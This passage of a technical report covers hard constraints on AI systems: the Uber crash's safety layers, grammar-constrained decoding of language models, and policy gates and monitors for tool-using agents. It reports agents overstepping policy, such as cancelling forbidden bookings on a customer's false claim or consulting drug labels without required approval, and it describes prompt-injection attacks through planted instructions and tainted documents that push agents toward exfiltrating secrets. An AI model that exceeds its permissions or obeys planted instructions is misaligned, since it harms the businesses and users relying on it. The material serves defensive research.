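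The rules increased overly slow driving by 29.5 per cent, which Vitelli and colleagues regard as a necessary trade-off. Some of this slowness must come from rules blocking safe actions, but the figures do not separate these cases from justified caution.

The remaining 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles amount to one every 217 miles. That rate is far too high for a car without a supervisor, even though any approach within 5 centimetres of an obstacle or the edge of the road counts as a collision. In one failure, the car was already close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The checks set no minimum distance from the line and did not fully allow for errors in predicting what other road users would do.

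The team also drove more than 150 miles in central San Francisco with human safety drivers on board. The fallback layer was in control for about 7.9 per cent of the time. The distance is too short to confirm the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, because a car with that rate would average about 0.7 collisions in 150 miles and have an even chance of finishing without one. All the results come from the developers' own tests.

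### A second system with its own sensors

A layer like SafetyNet's would have flagged little in Tempe until the last second or two before impact. It checks the planned trajectory against other road users' predicted paths, and Uber's software predicted that the woman would stand still or move along the next lane. Even 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was partly in the car's lane, the software had a plan to steer around her that seemed valid. If a learned planner and its rules receive the same wrong prediction, the rules cannot correct it.

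The Volvo had a separate, factory-installed emergency braking system that used its own radar to detect people and vehicles. It was inactive during the crash because Uber's system switched it off whenever automated driving was on. Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing one system's commands over the other's if both sent them.

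Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's path and walking speed. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the variations the car missed her, mostly because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

These results come from the manufacturer, assume ideal sensors, and look slightly better than the system's stated limits allow. The system could cut the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist, so a car traveling at about 43 mph would still be moving at more than 10 mph. But even a much smaller reduction in speed would have been better than an impact at 39 mph.

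When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's system on during automated driving. Uber's engineers had moved their own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which system takes priority, depending on the circumstances, when both command emergency braking.

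## Grammar rules imposed on a language model's next word

The driving rules failed largely because their inputs were wrong. A rule about the form of a text avoids that problem because software can read the text exactly. Language models often write for other programs, which may reject a whole output over one missing bracket. Engineers therefore enforce a formal grammar as the model writes, a technique called constrained decoding.

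### Masking one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. The system draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. The text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

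The grammar defines which complete texts are valid. For example, it might allow only whole numbers of one to three digits. For a grammar this simple, software builds an automaton like the one that tracked the water tank's valve.

| digits written so far | permitted next tokens |
|---|---|
| none | any digit |
| one or two | any digit or the end marker |
| three | the end marker |

Suppose the model has to calculate 17 × 6 and gives "The" a probability of 0.6, "1" 0.3 and "9" 0.1. The mask removes "The", and dividing by the remaining 0.4 gives "1" a probability of 0.75 and "9" 0.25. If the system draws "1", the automaton moves to the second row, and the next mask permits a digit or the end marker. The system applies the conditioning formula for hard rules separately at each token.

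JSON, a common notation for exchanging data, allows brackets inside brackets to any depth, which a finite automaton cannot track. For such grammars, *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) uses an incremental parser, a program that takes the partial text and returns the tokens that may follow. The method requires the model's token probabilities, which commercial services did not provide at the time. Several services now block the disallowed tokens themselves.

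A single token may contain more than one of the grammar's symbols, such as a quotation mark and a closing bracket. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that masks that handle this mismatch badly can significantly lower accuracy. Matching a large vocabulary to a grammar also takes time before generation starts. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, report preparing the masks 17.71 times faster than existing methods do.

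### What the mask guarantees

If the parser is correct, every finished output is valid under the grammar. As with any mask, at least one permitted option must have a probability above zero at each step. The output must also finish before it reaches any length limit. Otherwise, it may stop inside an open bracket, and the receiving program cannot read it.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models. Masks raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 per cent. Some of the outputs that were still invalid may have been cut off before they were complete.

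The guarantee covers only the form of the answer, so in the example the mask would accept "999" as the answer to 17 × 6. When a mask required XML, another data format, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano solved 29.5 per cent of maths problems, compared with 88.9 per cent when it answered freely. It wrote sentences such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer belonged. The older GPT-5 nano solved 86.7 per cent with the same prompt and mask. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training for JSON did not carry over to other formats.

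*The Constraint Tax* (2026) treats a wrong answer in a valid format as a bigger concern than invalid JSON. A program can detect invalid JSON and request another attempt, but it will accept a wrong answer if the format is valid.

The grammar may also be wrong. If it leaves out a construction that a correct program needs, the model cannot write that program. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) examines such mismatches between the grammar and the target language. When the two matched, the constraint helped a small model, Gemma-2-2B, more than the larger Qwen-2.5-32B.

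### Why masking favours bad beginnings

Suppose a text consists of two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. A valid ending follows A with probability 0.01 and B with probability 0.9.

| first token | probability | chance of a valid ending | probability of a valid text | share of the model's valid texts | share under the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
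| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 91% | 10% |

Without a mask, the model writes a valid text 9.9 per cent of the time, and 91 per cent of those texts begin with B. The mask allows either A or B as the first token because a valid ending can follow both, so the model still picks A 90 per cent of the time. After A, the mask removes 99 per cent of the probability and forces an ending the model would rarely have written.

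Conditioning each token on the rule by masking is therefore different from conditioning the whole text on it. Conditioning the whole text would keep the valid texts in their original proportions and move the distribution by −ln 0.099 = 2.3 nats, whereas masking each token moves it by 4.2 nats.

The system could get the right proportions by generating whole texts until one is valid, which takes about ten attempts here. With a strict grammar and a long text, it might never succeed in practice.

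Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrated the distortion with the model Mixtral-8x7B. When they prompted it for a binary string ending in 1, its output ended in 1 about 90 per cent of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepted only 00000 and the five-digit strings beginning with 1. The share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30 per cent, because a first digit of 0 forced four more zeros. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works out the same case for a model that gives every string equal probability. The grammar accepts 17 strings, so 00000 should make up one in 17 outputs, but under the mask it makes up half of them.

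An agent trained under a shield can use later rewards to learn which permitted actions lead to poor results, but a language model usually hasn't been trained under the mask. *GrammarRL* (2026) applies the mask during reinforcement learning and bases rewards on the complete output, so the model can learn to avoid beginnings that lead to poor results.

### Learning from earlier outputs

To condition on a valid whole, the system has to make the probability of each next token proportional to

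P(token | text so far) × c(text so far + token),

where c is the probability that the model, writing without a mask, would complete the text validly. Park and colleagues call c the expected future grammaticality. It is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. Masking in effect replaces every c above zero with 1. An exact calculation would have to add up the probabilities of all valid continuations, and their number can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

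Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates c from its own earlier outputs. It starts with c = 1 wherever a valid ending is possible, so it samples the first output just as ordinary masking does. If that output begins with A, the mask deletes 0.99 of the probability at the second token, and ASAp lowers c for A to 0.01. For the next output, A's weight is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and B's is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the probability of A drops from 90 to 8 per cent. After an output that begins with B, ASAp lowers c for B to 0.9, and A reaches its correct share of 9 per cent.

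In longer texts, ASAp passes such corrections back from the last token to the first. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates are never too low and approach the true values as the number of outputs grows.

They tested ASAp with the model Mistral-7B on 30 programming problems and six sentences to parse, drawing 2,000 outputs for each. On both sets of programming problems, ASAp came closer than ordinary masking to the correct distribution. Its total squared errors were 1.24 and 0.80, compared with 2.26 and 1.85 for masking. On the parsing task, ASAp was slightly further from the correct distribution than masking, but six sentences are too few to draw a conclusion.

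The effect on correctness varied widely. On one problem, 1,588 of ASAp's 2,000 programs were correct, compared with 12 under ordinary masking. On another, ASAp produced 69 correct programs and ordinary masking produced 363, because ASAp converged slowly and the bias of ordinary masking happened to push sampling toward the likeliest output. Even with exact estimates, ASAp would only reproduce the model's relative probabilities for valid programs, so it helps most when the model already tends to give correct ones higher probability.

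On some problems, ASAp's distribution had barely improved after 2,000 outputs, which makes it impractical for a user who wants one answer. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) approaches the same target with Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, which repeatedly propose a change to a sample and accept or reject it at random.

### Looking ahead with a simpler model

In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) estimate c with a second, simpler model. Their system, Ctrl-G, trains a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model's output. At each position, the hidden Markov model is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. That state determines the probabilities of the current token and of the next hidden state, regardless of the earlier text.

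This lets Ctrl-G calculate the look-ahead. It works backwards from the last token, computing the probability of a valid ending for every pair of a hidden state and an automaton state. It then multiplies the language model's probability for each next token by the estimated probability of a valid ending after that token, and renormalises.

If the simpler model estimates the chance of a valid ending at 0.02 after A and 0.8 after B, the weights are 0.018 and 0.08, and A has a probability of 18 per cent. That is twice the correct figure but far below the mask's 90. Such errors affect which valid text the system writes, but the automaton still excludes every invalid ending. A new rule requires only a new automaton, with no further training.

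Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a sentence that has to end with "in the park". A system that only masked tokens wrote unrelated text and added the phrase to the end. Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

In the main test, Ctrl-G used a hidden Markov model with about 2 billion parameters to steer TULU2-7B, a language model with 7 billion. The task was to continue a story or fill a gap in one while including given phrases, keeping to a word limit, or both. GPT-4 was instructed to meet the same requirements. Human raters, who did not know the requirements, scored the texts from 1 to 5.

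| task and system | met the requirements | average quality | met them with quality above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| continuing, Ctrl-G | 100% | 4.08 | 92% |
| continuing, GPT-4 | 57% | 4.40 | 56% |
| filling a gap, Ctrl-G | 100% | 3.67 | 79% |
| filling a gap, GPT-4 | 36% | 3.44 | 24% |

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models follow such instructions. Ctrl-G's 100 per cent comes from the automaton and would hold for any model the automaton steers. Ctrl-G requires extra computation at every token, which grows in proportion to the size of the automaton.

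### Do format rules harm reasoning?

Language models solve many problems more reliably if they write out intermediate steps before the answer. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that format rules interfere with this. On school maths problems, LLaMA-3-8B scored 75 per cent in free text but 49 per cent when the prompt specified a JSON layout. On another task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not help. On a medical classification task, however, JSON mode made Gemini 1.5 Flash considerably more accurate. Tam and colleagues suggest this was because it limited the possible answers.

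The LLaMA comparison changed only the prompt and used no mask. Formatting errors appeared in 23 per cent of that model's JSON answers to the maths problems. These errors may account for much of the loss, and a mask would have prevented them. Tam and colleagues reply that formatting errors are not the main cause in general. On a task of joining the last letters of several names, the same model made almost no such errors in JSON, yet it scored 38 points lower than in free text.

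dottxt, a company that develops constrained-decoding software, objected in 2024 that the comparisons were unfair. Lee and colleagues later separated the request for a format from its enforcement. They gave six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters problems in maths, science and logic, and compared free text, a prompt that requested a format, and the same prompt with a mask.

| condition | average accuracy |
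|---|---|
| free text | 61.5% |
| format requested | 57.3% |
| format requested and enforced | 55.7% |

Most of the loss came from the request, and the mask added 1.6 points on average. The mask's share was larger in some models, such as OLMo 3 7B, which lost 3.5 points from the request alone and 6.7 with both.

Lee and colleagues link the loss to changes in how much the models wrote. Formatted answers were shorter than free ones in 71 per cent of comparisons, and correct answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most. Letting a model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second pass raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 points over a single formatted pass. It significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad first raised accuracy more on average, by 9.2 points, but significantly lowered it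 in 11 comparisons.

Newer commercial models seem less affected. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better on average when asked for a format than when not, and slightly better still with a JSON mask. Both are smaller, cheaper models, and Lee and colleagues did not test the largest ones.

Evidence of harm continues to appear for small models. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that some of them performed worse on tasks under constrained decoding. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), a model's accuracy fell from 50 to 38 per cent when it had to correct its own answers in an enforced structure. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The baseline was free text, so this experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the mask from that of the requested structure.

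### A proof that masking does no harm

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that a mask on the final answer cannot lower the probability of the correct one if the grammar permits the correct answer and the prompt and prior reasoning are the same with and without the mask. At each token of the correct answer, the mask divides the token's probability by Z, the total probability of the tokens the grammar allows. Z is never above 1, so the answer's probability rises or stays the same.

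This result is compatible with the distortion in the A/B example. Suppose B followed by its valid ending is the correct answer, and A followed by its valid ending is a wrong one. Masking raises the probability of the correct answer from 9 to 10 per cent, as the proof requires, but it also raises the probability of the wrong answer from 0.9 to 90 per cent. Under the proof's scoring, an invalid output counts as wrong, so only the improvement shows. A system that can detect invalid outputs and try again would do much better without the mask, because redrawing until the output is valid gives the correct answer 91 per cent of the time.

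In tests on recent open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that masks consistently matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and expected format stayed the same. The largest gains, up to 17.4 per cent, came from masks that also encoded knowledge about the answer. In the task of joining the last letters of four names, for example, the mask permitted only four-letter answers. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned freely and extracted the answer in a second pass, its accuracy was 89.6 per cent without a mask and 91.6 per cent with one. It averaged 77 per cent when it had to reason inside a JSON field under a mask, and its accuracy varied widely between prompts.

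Lee and colleagues found a small loss from masks where Nguyen and colleagues found gains, probably partly because they scored answers differently. Lee and colleagues tried to recover the answer even from badly formatted outputs, so repairing the format with a mask did little to raise the score. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if software could not extract it. Many of Lee and colleagues' masks also constrained the reasoning, where the proof doesn't apply. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that constraining the reasoning can help or hurt. Making the model begin with "Let's think step by step" generally raised accuracy, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on competition maths by 6.6 per cent.

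### Constraining only the answer

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for not applying the grammar to the model's reasoning. A language model runs a fixed number of layers per token, however long the input is. If its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length, one step can solve only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve.

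Suppose a model is asked whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets, and the grammar permits only "yes" or "no". The model then has to decide in a single step. Most complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that this problem lies outside TC⁰. If they are right, no model of this kind can answer correctly for every network.

Intermediate tokens remove the limit because the model can record its progress in them and continue from there. For any algorithm, some model can carry it out step by step this way. Banerjee and colleagues prove that this still holds under a grammar that allows suitable reasoning steps before the constrained answer.

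The impossibility result covers only grammars with a finite number of possible outputs, so it doesn't apply to a JSON format with an unlimited field for reasoning. It also concerns inputs of every size and doesn't predict how much accuracy a model will lose on a particular test. The positive result shows that a suitable model exists, but not whether a trained model makes good use of the extra tokens.

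Their algorithm, CRANE, turns the mask on and off. The prompt tells the model to put mathematical expressions between the markers << and >>. The model writes freely until it produces the opening marker, follows the grammar until the closing marker, and then writes freely again. The table shows accuracy on maths word problems whose answers are formulas.

| model | mask from the start | free reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
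|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22% | 26% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 30% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13% | 21% | 31% |
| QwQ-32B | 38% | 43% | 46% |

CRANE did best with all nine models tested, but reasoning made the output longer, with Qwen2.5-1.5B averaging 131 tokens per problem instead of 25. In a second test, models translated English statements into formal logic. Llama-3.1-8B scored 46 per cent with CRANE, 39 with a full mask and 32 with no mask. The full mask may have done relatively well on this test because its grammar allowed reasoning in comments.

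CRANE's guarantee depends on the learned model, because the mask stays off until the model writes the opening marker. Across the nine models, 88 to 100 per cent of the formulas were valid.

*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, lets the model write without the mask until it produces the marker that ends its text. The system then starts the mask and makes the model write a formatted answer. In tests that included Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and SmolLM3 models, every output had a valid format, and the method added 5 to 20 tokens. An earlier version could start the mask in the middle of the reasoning, and its accuracy on school maths problems was more than 30 per cent lower.

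## Policy rules for language-model agents that use tools

A grammar can guarantee that a language model's request to another program is well formed, but the request can still violate a policy. For example, an airline's booking software may cancel any reservation whose number is in the right format, even if the fare conditions forbid cancellation. Companies now let language models make such requests, known as tool calls, to give refunds, send emails and change records. They can put their policy in the model's instructions, but the model may not follow it. To enforce the policy, engineers add a check that runs before the model's proposed call is executed.

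### One cancellation, step by step

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested such checks, which they call gates, in *Reason Less, Verify More*. They used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service problems. A second language model plays the customer, and a program scores each run by the final state of the airline's database. The tools carry out any well-formed call, even if the airline's policy forbids it.

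Suppose the policy lets customers cancel a cheap fare only if they booked it within the last 24 hours or have insurance. A customer who booked five days ago without insurance tells the agent that she booked this morning and asks for a refund. The agent decides to cancel the booking.

1. Trigger. The model writes a call to the cancellation tool with the reservation number. Because this tool changes the database, the system holds the call and runs the gate.
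2. Facts. The gate reads the fare, the booking time, the insurance status and any flights already taken. It gets them from the database and ignores the conversation.
3. Verdict. The booking is five days old and uninsured, so the gate rejects the call. The cancellation tool never runs, and the database stays as it was.
4. Message. In place of the tool's result, the model receives a refusal with the reason. It can then explain the policy to the customer or look for something the policy allows.

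One benchmark task includes a false claim of this kind. Agents with gates solved it in all 16 runs, while agents without them solved it in at most one of 16.

A gate is a hard rule applied to a whole tool call. Like a shield that rejects an action, it makes the model choose again. However, the refusal becomes part of the model's input, which changes the probabilities for its next choice. The model may switch to a permitted call or propose the same one again.

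Reddy and colleagues let a tool call go through if the gate checking it crashes, so that programming errors don't block valid calls. The rule is therefore enforced only while the gate's code works. A company that considered a wrong refund worse than a delayed one would block the call instead.

AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun published in 2025, gives developers a small language for writing policy rules for agents that use tools. Each rule specifies an event that triggers it and the conditions to check. People write the entire rule, and the language model only proposes tool calls.

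### Rules about earlier events

Whether a call breaks a policy can depend on what happened before it. An email to an outside address is usually harmless, but not if it contains confidential data and the idea of sending it came from a stranger's document. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE for rules of this kind. Its rules use Datalog, a logic language with the same ":-" for "if" as ProbLog but without the probabilities:

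Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).

FORGE blocks an action that sends something outside if untrusted material may have influenced the action and the action may carry a secret. Suppose the agent reads a supplier's document, then a confidential file, and then tries to email the supplier. FORGE keeps a graph that links each event to the later ones it may have influenced. A rule marks an event as tainted if it depends on a tainted event, so the mark spreads from the document to the email through any number of steps. The mark for secret data spreads the same way from the confidential file. The email ends up with both marks, so FORGE blocks it.

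The graph treats every earlier message given to the model as a possible influence, even if it had no effect on the model's output. Unnecessary links can lead to acceptable actions being blocked, while a missing link can hide a violation. If one rule allows an action and another denies it, the denial takes priority.

FORGE guarantees that a call the rules deny will not run. As with hard rules generally, this holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect, the facts it receives are correct, and the written rules match what their author meant.

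Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, measured what a check misses when it considers only the current call. They wrote nine sequences of calls that broke the rules for a military medical-evacuation agent, and nine that did not. The check missed six of the nine violations and interfered with three of the nine harmless sequences. Their monitor, which also tracked earlier events, locations and the wording of records, made no mistakes in its stricter setting. However, they had designed the violations around their monitor's rules, so the test favours it.

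### Manuals that a model translates

Writing rules by hand takes time, and each of the τ²-bench policies is hundreds of lines long. FORGE can use a language model to translate a policy into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that the translation may omit or distort a condition and that someone has to validate it. ShieldAgent, which Chen, Kang and Li published in 2025, derives its rules from policy documents. It evaluates some of the rules' conditions with ordinary code and others with a language model.

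*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) combines translated rules with the game-solving method behind the water-tank shield. In its example, a travel manual requires the agent to check the distance before booking, forbids booking flights under 500 kilometres, and allows booking business class only for an urgent trip when no economy seat is left.

One language model translates the manual into temporal logic and into limits on the values in each tool call. Another writes example runs and labels each as compliant or not. A conventional program checks whether the rules classify the runs the same way as the labels, and the models revise the rules or the labels until the two match or the process reaches a limit on the number of rounds. A match is some evidence that the translation is right, but both models could misread the manual in the same way.

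The requirement to check the distance becomes

¬book W check,

where W means "weak until": no booking until a distance check has taken place, and none at all if it never does. The system keeps a separate record for each route, so checking Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

MENTOR uses these formulas to compute which calls are unsafe at each point and which would advance the task. If the agent tries to book a train too early, MENTOR refuses the call, cites the manual, and suggests the missing distance check with the two cities filled in. If engineers have access to the model's token probabilities, MENTOR can also mask the tokens of unsafe calls.

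During a run, another language model converts free text into facts. For instance, it has to label a reply about a 700-kilometre journey as "500 kilometres or more". If the label is wrong, the program that applies the rules will reach a wrong verdict even though its logic is correct.

Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with AgentSpec on tasks that require following a manual. The table gives the share of tasks that the open-weight model Gemma 4 completed correctly in all five attempts.

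| check | business operations, 47 tasks | retail, 57 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 51% | 16% |
| AgentSpec | 62% | 19% |
| MENTOR | 72% | 40% |

The standard errors are 5 to 7 points, so the gap between AgentSpec and MENTOR is clear only in retail. Anand and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules with MENTOR's translation process, so the gap probably comes less from better rules than from MENTOR's advice on what to do next and its use of a language model to read free text. Their version of AgentSpec matched fixed keywords and patterns instead. Without advice on what to do next, agents often repeated the blocked call.

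### A forecast from past runs

ProbGuard checks a rule against a Markov model learned from the agent's past runs. The model records how often one kind of situation led to another, which ProbGuard uses to estimate the risk of a later violation. Suppose 200 recorded runs reached a point where the agent had read a confidential file and started an email, and 16 of them ended in a violation. The estimated risk is 8 per cent, so with a limit of 5 per cent, ProbGuard would intervene before the agent had proposed any forbidden call.

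This estimate applies to new runs only if the agent behaves as it did in the recorded ones. A new model version, new instructions or the guard itself can change that behavior. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that two systems can behave identically without a guard, so that records of unguarded runs cannot distinguish them, and still behave differently with one. After the same refusal, the agent in one system stops safely, while the agent in the other proposes a new violation.

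| check | written by people | learned, or left to a model | what follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple gates, AgentSpec | rules and the code that reads the facts | nothing | a call that a rule forbids does not run, if the facts are right and the code works |
| FORGE | rules, and labels for trusted and secret sources | translation of the policy, if wanted | a denied call does not run, if the monitor intercepts every relevant call and records what influenced it |
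| ShieldAgent | the policy document | extraction of rules, and some judgements of fact | verdicts are only as reliable as the extracted rules and the model's judgements |
| MENTOR | the manual | translation into rules, and the reading of free text | calls obey the translated rules, if the model reads the text correctly |
| ProbGuard | the definition of a violation and the risk limit | probabilities from past runs | an estimate of risk that holds if new runs resemble old ones |

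### How a refusal can complete a task

Reddy and colleagues found that gates, which can only reject an agent's actions, increased the number of tasks it completed. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, 50 airline tasks and ran each one five times. With four gates, its success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. A repeat with different random seeds and 15 runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent.

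The gates help because a forbidden change to the database usually ruins the task permanently. Without gates, 78 per cent of the observed failures left the database in a wrong state and produced no error message, so the agent had no reason to correct itself. A refusal keeps the database intact and shows the agent that something is wrong. The gain was concentrated in the 26 tasks where a gate blocked an action. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent. The agent also became more consistent, with the share of tasks it would complete in all five attempts rising from 8 to 26 per cent.

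Palumbo and colleagues found a similar pattern with more capable models. FORGE raised the average success rate of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the airline tasks from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent. FORGE blocked at least one call in 33 of the 150 pairs of task and model. Success in those 33 pairs rose by 31.1 points, which accounts for the whole average gain. GPT-5.2 gained most, from 63.0 to 77.5 per cent, while Gemini's score fell from 82.5 to 81.0.

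On the retail tasks, FORGE raised average success by only 1.1 points. Many retail tools already reject forbidden changes and return an error, so an outside check has less to prevent. In a small retail test by Reddy and colleagues, gates reduced successful runs from 40 to 37 out of 64. Much of the loss came from a bug that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

Individual gates varied widely in quality. Reddy and colleagues counted a refusal as a false block if the benchmark's reference solution included the refused change.

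| gate | refusals | correct | false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| cancellation conditions | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| changes to basic economy fares (not among the four) | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The baggage gate was wrong 19 times out of 20, although its author wrote it from the same policy as the other gates. Reddy and colleagues attribute almost the whole gain to the cancellation gate. Removing that gate lowered the success rate by only 2, apparently in percentage points, so the removal test does not fully support their claim. Removing any of the other gates raised the rate by 3 to 6.

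A correct refusal did not always lead to success. In one task, GPT-4o mini was refused repeatedly, never found a permitted solution, and failed all five times. The gates were also written with the test tasks in mind, and no test checked whether stating the same rules more firmly in the prompt would have helped as much. Some of the gain may come from the explanation in the refusal rather than from the block itself.

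### What the checks cost

Applying the rules takes little time and money. FORGE's monitor typically reached a verdict in under a millisecond, and on τ²-bench it added less than 7 per cent to the running time and less than 4 per cent to the cost of the models. MENTOR's component for reading free text cost at most 1.2 US cents per task.

The larger delays and expenses come from what the agent does after a refusal. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a team of agents that assesses the side effects of medicines and needs a supervisor's approval to consult official drug labels. Without FORGE, the agents consulted labels without approval 40 times in 15 runs. With it, they ran into 40 refusals, asked for approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct either way, but with FORGE the average run took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4 and cost 7.1 cents instead of 5.9.

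A broad rule can also make an agent much less useful. In the AgentDojo test, some of the material an agent reads contains instructions planted by an attacker. Palumbo and colleagues ran AgentDojo's GPT-4o agent with four defences, all of which repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| defence | harmless tasks completed | attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| repeated request only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
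| plus a list of permitted tools, chosen by a model | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| plus FORGE, checking what the user asked for and where each value came from | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| plus FORGE, refusing consequential calls after any untrusted content | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The last two rows use the same monitor. The stricter rule prevented only a few more attacks but cut the number of completed tasks almost in half, because agents often need to act on something they have read.

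Kekatos and colleagues also tested their monitor with a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, in control. Planted instructions led the model to a forbidden state in 6 of 12 runs without the monitor and in none with it. However, the monitor refused more calls in runs without planted instructions, an average of 4.6 per run compared with 2.4 in runs with them. The refusals in runs without planted instructions were not necessarily mistakes, since a harmless task can include a call that lacks a required approval. The difference may also be due to chance, because the test used only one small model and 12 runs per condition.

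Their larger test used a scripted planner instead of a language model. In 400 simulated evacuations, the script looked for the fastest hospital, but it did not include the rules for sharing medical records. It broke those rules in 77 per cent of runs without the monitor and in none with it. Under the monitor, the share of runs in which it delivered the record fell from 100 to 85 per cent. In the other 60 runs, no permitted hospital was within reach. Refusals added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning. A language model could need more, because the script always interpreted a refusal correctly.

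### Bans and duties

No gate can perfectly enforce every rule if it must decide before each action takes effect and cannot undo the action afterwards. Ray proves that an ideal gate, which blocks every violation and never changes a sequence of actions that complies with the policy, exists only for safety rules. These are rules whose violation shows after a finite number of steps. The gate also needs enough memory to track whether the actions so far comply.

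Many bans meet these conditions. The gate can enforce "never transfer more than 1,000 dollars a day to one recipient" by keeping a running total for each recipient and day, and "send nothing after the user withdraws permission" by recording one event, the withdrawal.

A gate that must allow or block each call at once cannot enforce the rule "Every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation." If it allows the payment, the agent may never send the confirmation, and the gate can't take the money back. Blocking the payment would also stop an agent that would have confirmed. The agent never definitely breaks the rule, because it could always confirm later. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would solve the problem. Letting the gate replace one call with another does not allow it to enforce any more rules.

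A designer can replace the duty to send a confirmation with a ban, such as "after a payment, do nothing else until the confirmation has gone out". The gate can enforce this ban, but an agent that stops acting altogether obeys it without ever sending the confirmation.

MENTOR uses a ban of this kind to stop the agent from ending a run while a duty is open, and it sends the agent a reminder of what remains to be done. After a preset number of calls, the run ends even if the duty is still open. The version of MENTOR that works on token probabilities also adds a bonus to the tokens of a call that would fulfil the duty, and the bonus grows with every step the agent puts it off. Suppose such a token has a probability of 0.05 and the bonus is 0.1 per step. After one step, its probability is 0.15/1.1 = 0.14, and after ten it is 1.05/2 = 0.53. The bonus acts as a soft rule whose weight increases with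 time, so the agent becomes more likely to act but is never certain to.

Kekatos and colleagues' monitor can block a launch that lacks clearance. It has no rules about the future, so it cannot express the requirement that a casualty eventually reach a surgeon.

Ray also asks whether software can find mistakes in a set of rules before anyone uses it, such as a rule that could never block anything. No program can do this in every case if the rules may use two counters that go both up and down and can be tested for zero. It is possible for a more limited language, which still covers spending caps and withdrawn permissions.

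### Facts that only a judge can read

These results assume that the gate has the facts it needs. A database can supply the date of a booking, but the rule "never email personal data to an unapproved address" requires a person or a program to recognise personal data. A language model can do this by scoring each call for possible violations, and the gate then blocks calls that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more permitted calls.

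For any limit on misses, a judge's rate of false blocks has a minimum that depends on the information available to the judge. Ray uses a classical result from statistics to show that combining judges or adding processing cannot lower this minimum without new information. Misses also add up over a run, as small risks do under a soft rule.

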